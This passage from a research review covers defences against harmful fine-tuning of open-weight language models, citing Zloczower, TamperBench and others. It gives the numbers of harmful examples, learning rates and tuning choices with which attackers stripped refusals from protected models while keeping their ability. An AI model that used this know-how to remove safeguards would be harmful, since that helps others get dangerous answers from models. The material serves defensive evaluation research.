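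Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences, including Vaccine, Booster and Self-Degraded Defense, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each protected model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 gradient steps at a batch size of eight. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and saved 21 checkpoints per run. A judge called StrongREJECT scored from 0 to 1 how useful the models' answers to 1,000 harmful requests would be to the person asking. They also tracked the models' ability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

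Every protected model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The average increase was 0.372, and the smallest was 0.022. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the unprotected one reached 0.528.

Other runs had more mixed results. A defence called VAA, which concentrates on the safety examples that the model handles worst, kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates, but it lowered the model's ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the level of guessing, so the model would be of little use to an attacker. Vaccine failed more completely on Llama-2, where harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and ability improved.

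Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most defences delay harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, but their curves give only modest support for a delay. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model. Every example in that 1,125-step pass was new, so the rise could come from more steps, more examples or both. Each setting had only one run. The clearest result is that a model's initial harmlessness and its results in short tests are poor predictors of how harmful it eventually becomes.

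### When the attacker can tune the settings

Attackers can change more than the length of training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower and colleagues, repeating an attack with different random seeds sometimes overturned the original conclusions, as did changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or fine-tuning data. An attacker can make any of these changes without designing an attack for the particular defence.

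Minor training settings can also distort comparisons between defences. An and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on the same harmful data with and without a ten-step warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate. The warm-up lowered the attack success rate from 25.2% to 6.1% with the restrained loss of Qi, Panda and colleagues, and from 60.9% to 17.8% with the defence Lisa. With ordinary fine-tuning the rate was about 87% either way, so testing only an unprotected model would not have shown that the warm-up mattered.

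Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched for the attacker's best settings instead of fixing them. They tested nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had protected. The fine-tuning attacks used 1,350 examples. For nearly every combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings, varying the learning rate, the number of steps (up to 1,024) and the prompt format. They then kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth.

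The limit on lost ability matters because an attack can look successful even when it ruins the model. When no limit was set, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack. The released TAR model did best among the protected models. Its highest score was 0.12 below that of the unprotected Llama, and it refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the unprotected Llama. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any attack, against roughly 45% for the original model. About eight points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

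Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences, each on three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, Self-Degraded Defense and two others left average harmfulness across the malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected models' scores. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and still left harmfulness at 0.70 or above.

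Some of these failures could come from the defences' settings, most of which were taken from the original papers and may not suit newer models. The researchers therefore tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR, first against a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning Booster against this attack improved Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but the Llama-3-8B base model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

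Two per cent of 1,350 examples is 27, but if the attack ran for 64 steps with a batch size of 16, the model would see only about 20 harmful examples in total. Tuned Booster therefore seems to raise n* for Qwen3-8B above about 20, but not as far as 1,350. The true limit could be anywhere between those two numbers. The full attack also differed in length and included no harmless data.

An attacker needs far fewer than 1,350 examples when the model has no special protection. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best attack scored about 0.63 with 64 harmful examples and only about 0.7 with 3,000. Larger models were no safer, with scores of 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.86 on Qwen3-32B using 64 examples.

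Estimates of how long defences last differ by orders of magnitude. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint of a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers found that the best last several hundred. A later version of the review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), describes leading methods as consistently failing within dozens of steps. Harmless data can also break defences. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods, which try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model.

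### Fine-tuning services and open weights

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can limit the volume of data so that fewer than 1,000 harmful examples reach a filter with a 99% catch rate. The limit has to cover all the data a model learns from, because a customer could get around a limit on each upload by spreading the harmful data over several jobs. The provider should also keep scoring examples with the original model. Hu and colleagues found that their filter stopped working when they calculated the scores with a model that had already learned from harmful data.

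Adding safety data can help with what the filter misses, but its effect varies greatly. In *BackdoorAlign*, 11 safety examples with a secret prompt held the attack success rate to 10.6% on a mixture of dialogue summaries and harmful examples. Hu and colleagues tried the same method with the same numbers of examples, but they used a different model and harmful dataset and shortened three of the 11 safety examples. Their attack success rate was 84%. Adding 100 ordinary safety examples gave 93%. A provider can't rely on a fixed amount of safety data without testing the result.

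The provider's main advantage is that it can retest the model, so it doesn't have to know in advance how much harmful data the customer used. If the model fails, the provider can filter the data again, repair the model with a few refusals or reject the job. For GradShield, scoring the examples takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning, and each round of filtering adds another full fine-tuning run. Datasets that pass the first test need neither the scoring nor the extra run.

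A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot enforce any of these measures, because anyone who has the weights can skip the filter, leave out the safety data and ignore the test. Hossain and colleagues point out that only defences already in the model at release can still work. The table compares what the main defences use with the harmful data they have been tested against. Percentages are shares of harmful or unrefused answers, and decimals are StrongREJECT scores.

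| Defence | Works with open weights | Data the defence uses | Harmful data in the test | Test conditions | Harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradShield | No | One harmful request and a safety test | 700 of 1,000 examples | Three passes, two rounds of filtering | 0% |
| GradShield | No | The same | 900 of 1,000 examples | The same | 25% |
| Two reference models | No | 2,500 harmful examples | 100 examples | Llama-2, 25 passes | 2.1% |
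| Antidote | No | 5,000 safety and 2,000 harmful examples | 2,500 of 5,000 examples | Llama-2, 20 passes | 64.5% |
| Vaccine | Yes | 5,000 safety examples | 250 of 5,000 examples | Llama-2, 20 passes | 80.2% |
| Booster, tuned | Yes | 2,500 to 10,000 each of safety and harmful examples | About 27 of 1,350 examples | Qwen3-8B, at most 64 steps | 0.07 |
| Booster, tuned | Yes | The same | 1,350 examples | Three models, up to 1,024 steps | At least 0.82 |
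| TAR | Yes | Preferred and rejected answers from Anthropic conversations | 1,350 examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average of malicious attacks | 0.79 |
| VAA | Yes | Safety examples in groups | 9,000 examples | Zephyr, 3,375 steps | At most 0.069, with low ability |

The rows come from different models and judges, so small differences between them mean little. But every defence that kept harm low despite hundreds of harmful examples, without a large loss of ability, requires the defender to control the fine-tuning. GradShield could also discard most of the harmful data before the final run, whereas the open-weight defences had to withstand all of it.

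For a publisher, n* has to exceed the size of any dataset that an attacker could collect, at any learning rate and for any number of steps the attacker could run. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues on attacks against image classifiers and other models. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the length of an attack to check that its success rate doesn't rise, and add that most attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. A defence has not passed if harmfulness is still rising when the test stops, even if the last score is low.

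Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences against fine-tuning can also fail against simpler changes to the model, so surviving fine-tuning would not be enough. The most durable protection for open weights so far is the pretraining filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which held for about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but it can't stop an attacker from training away refusals on subjects that the developer left in the data.
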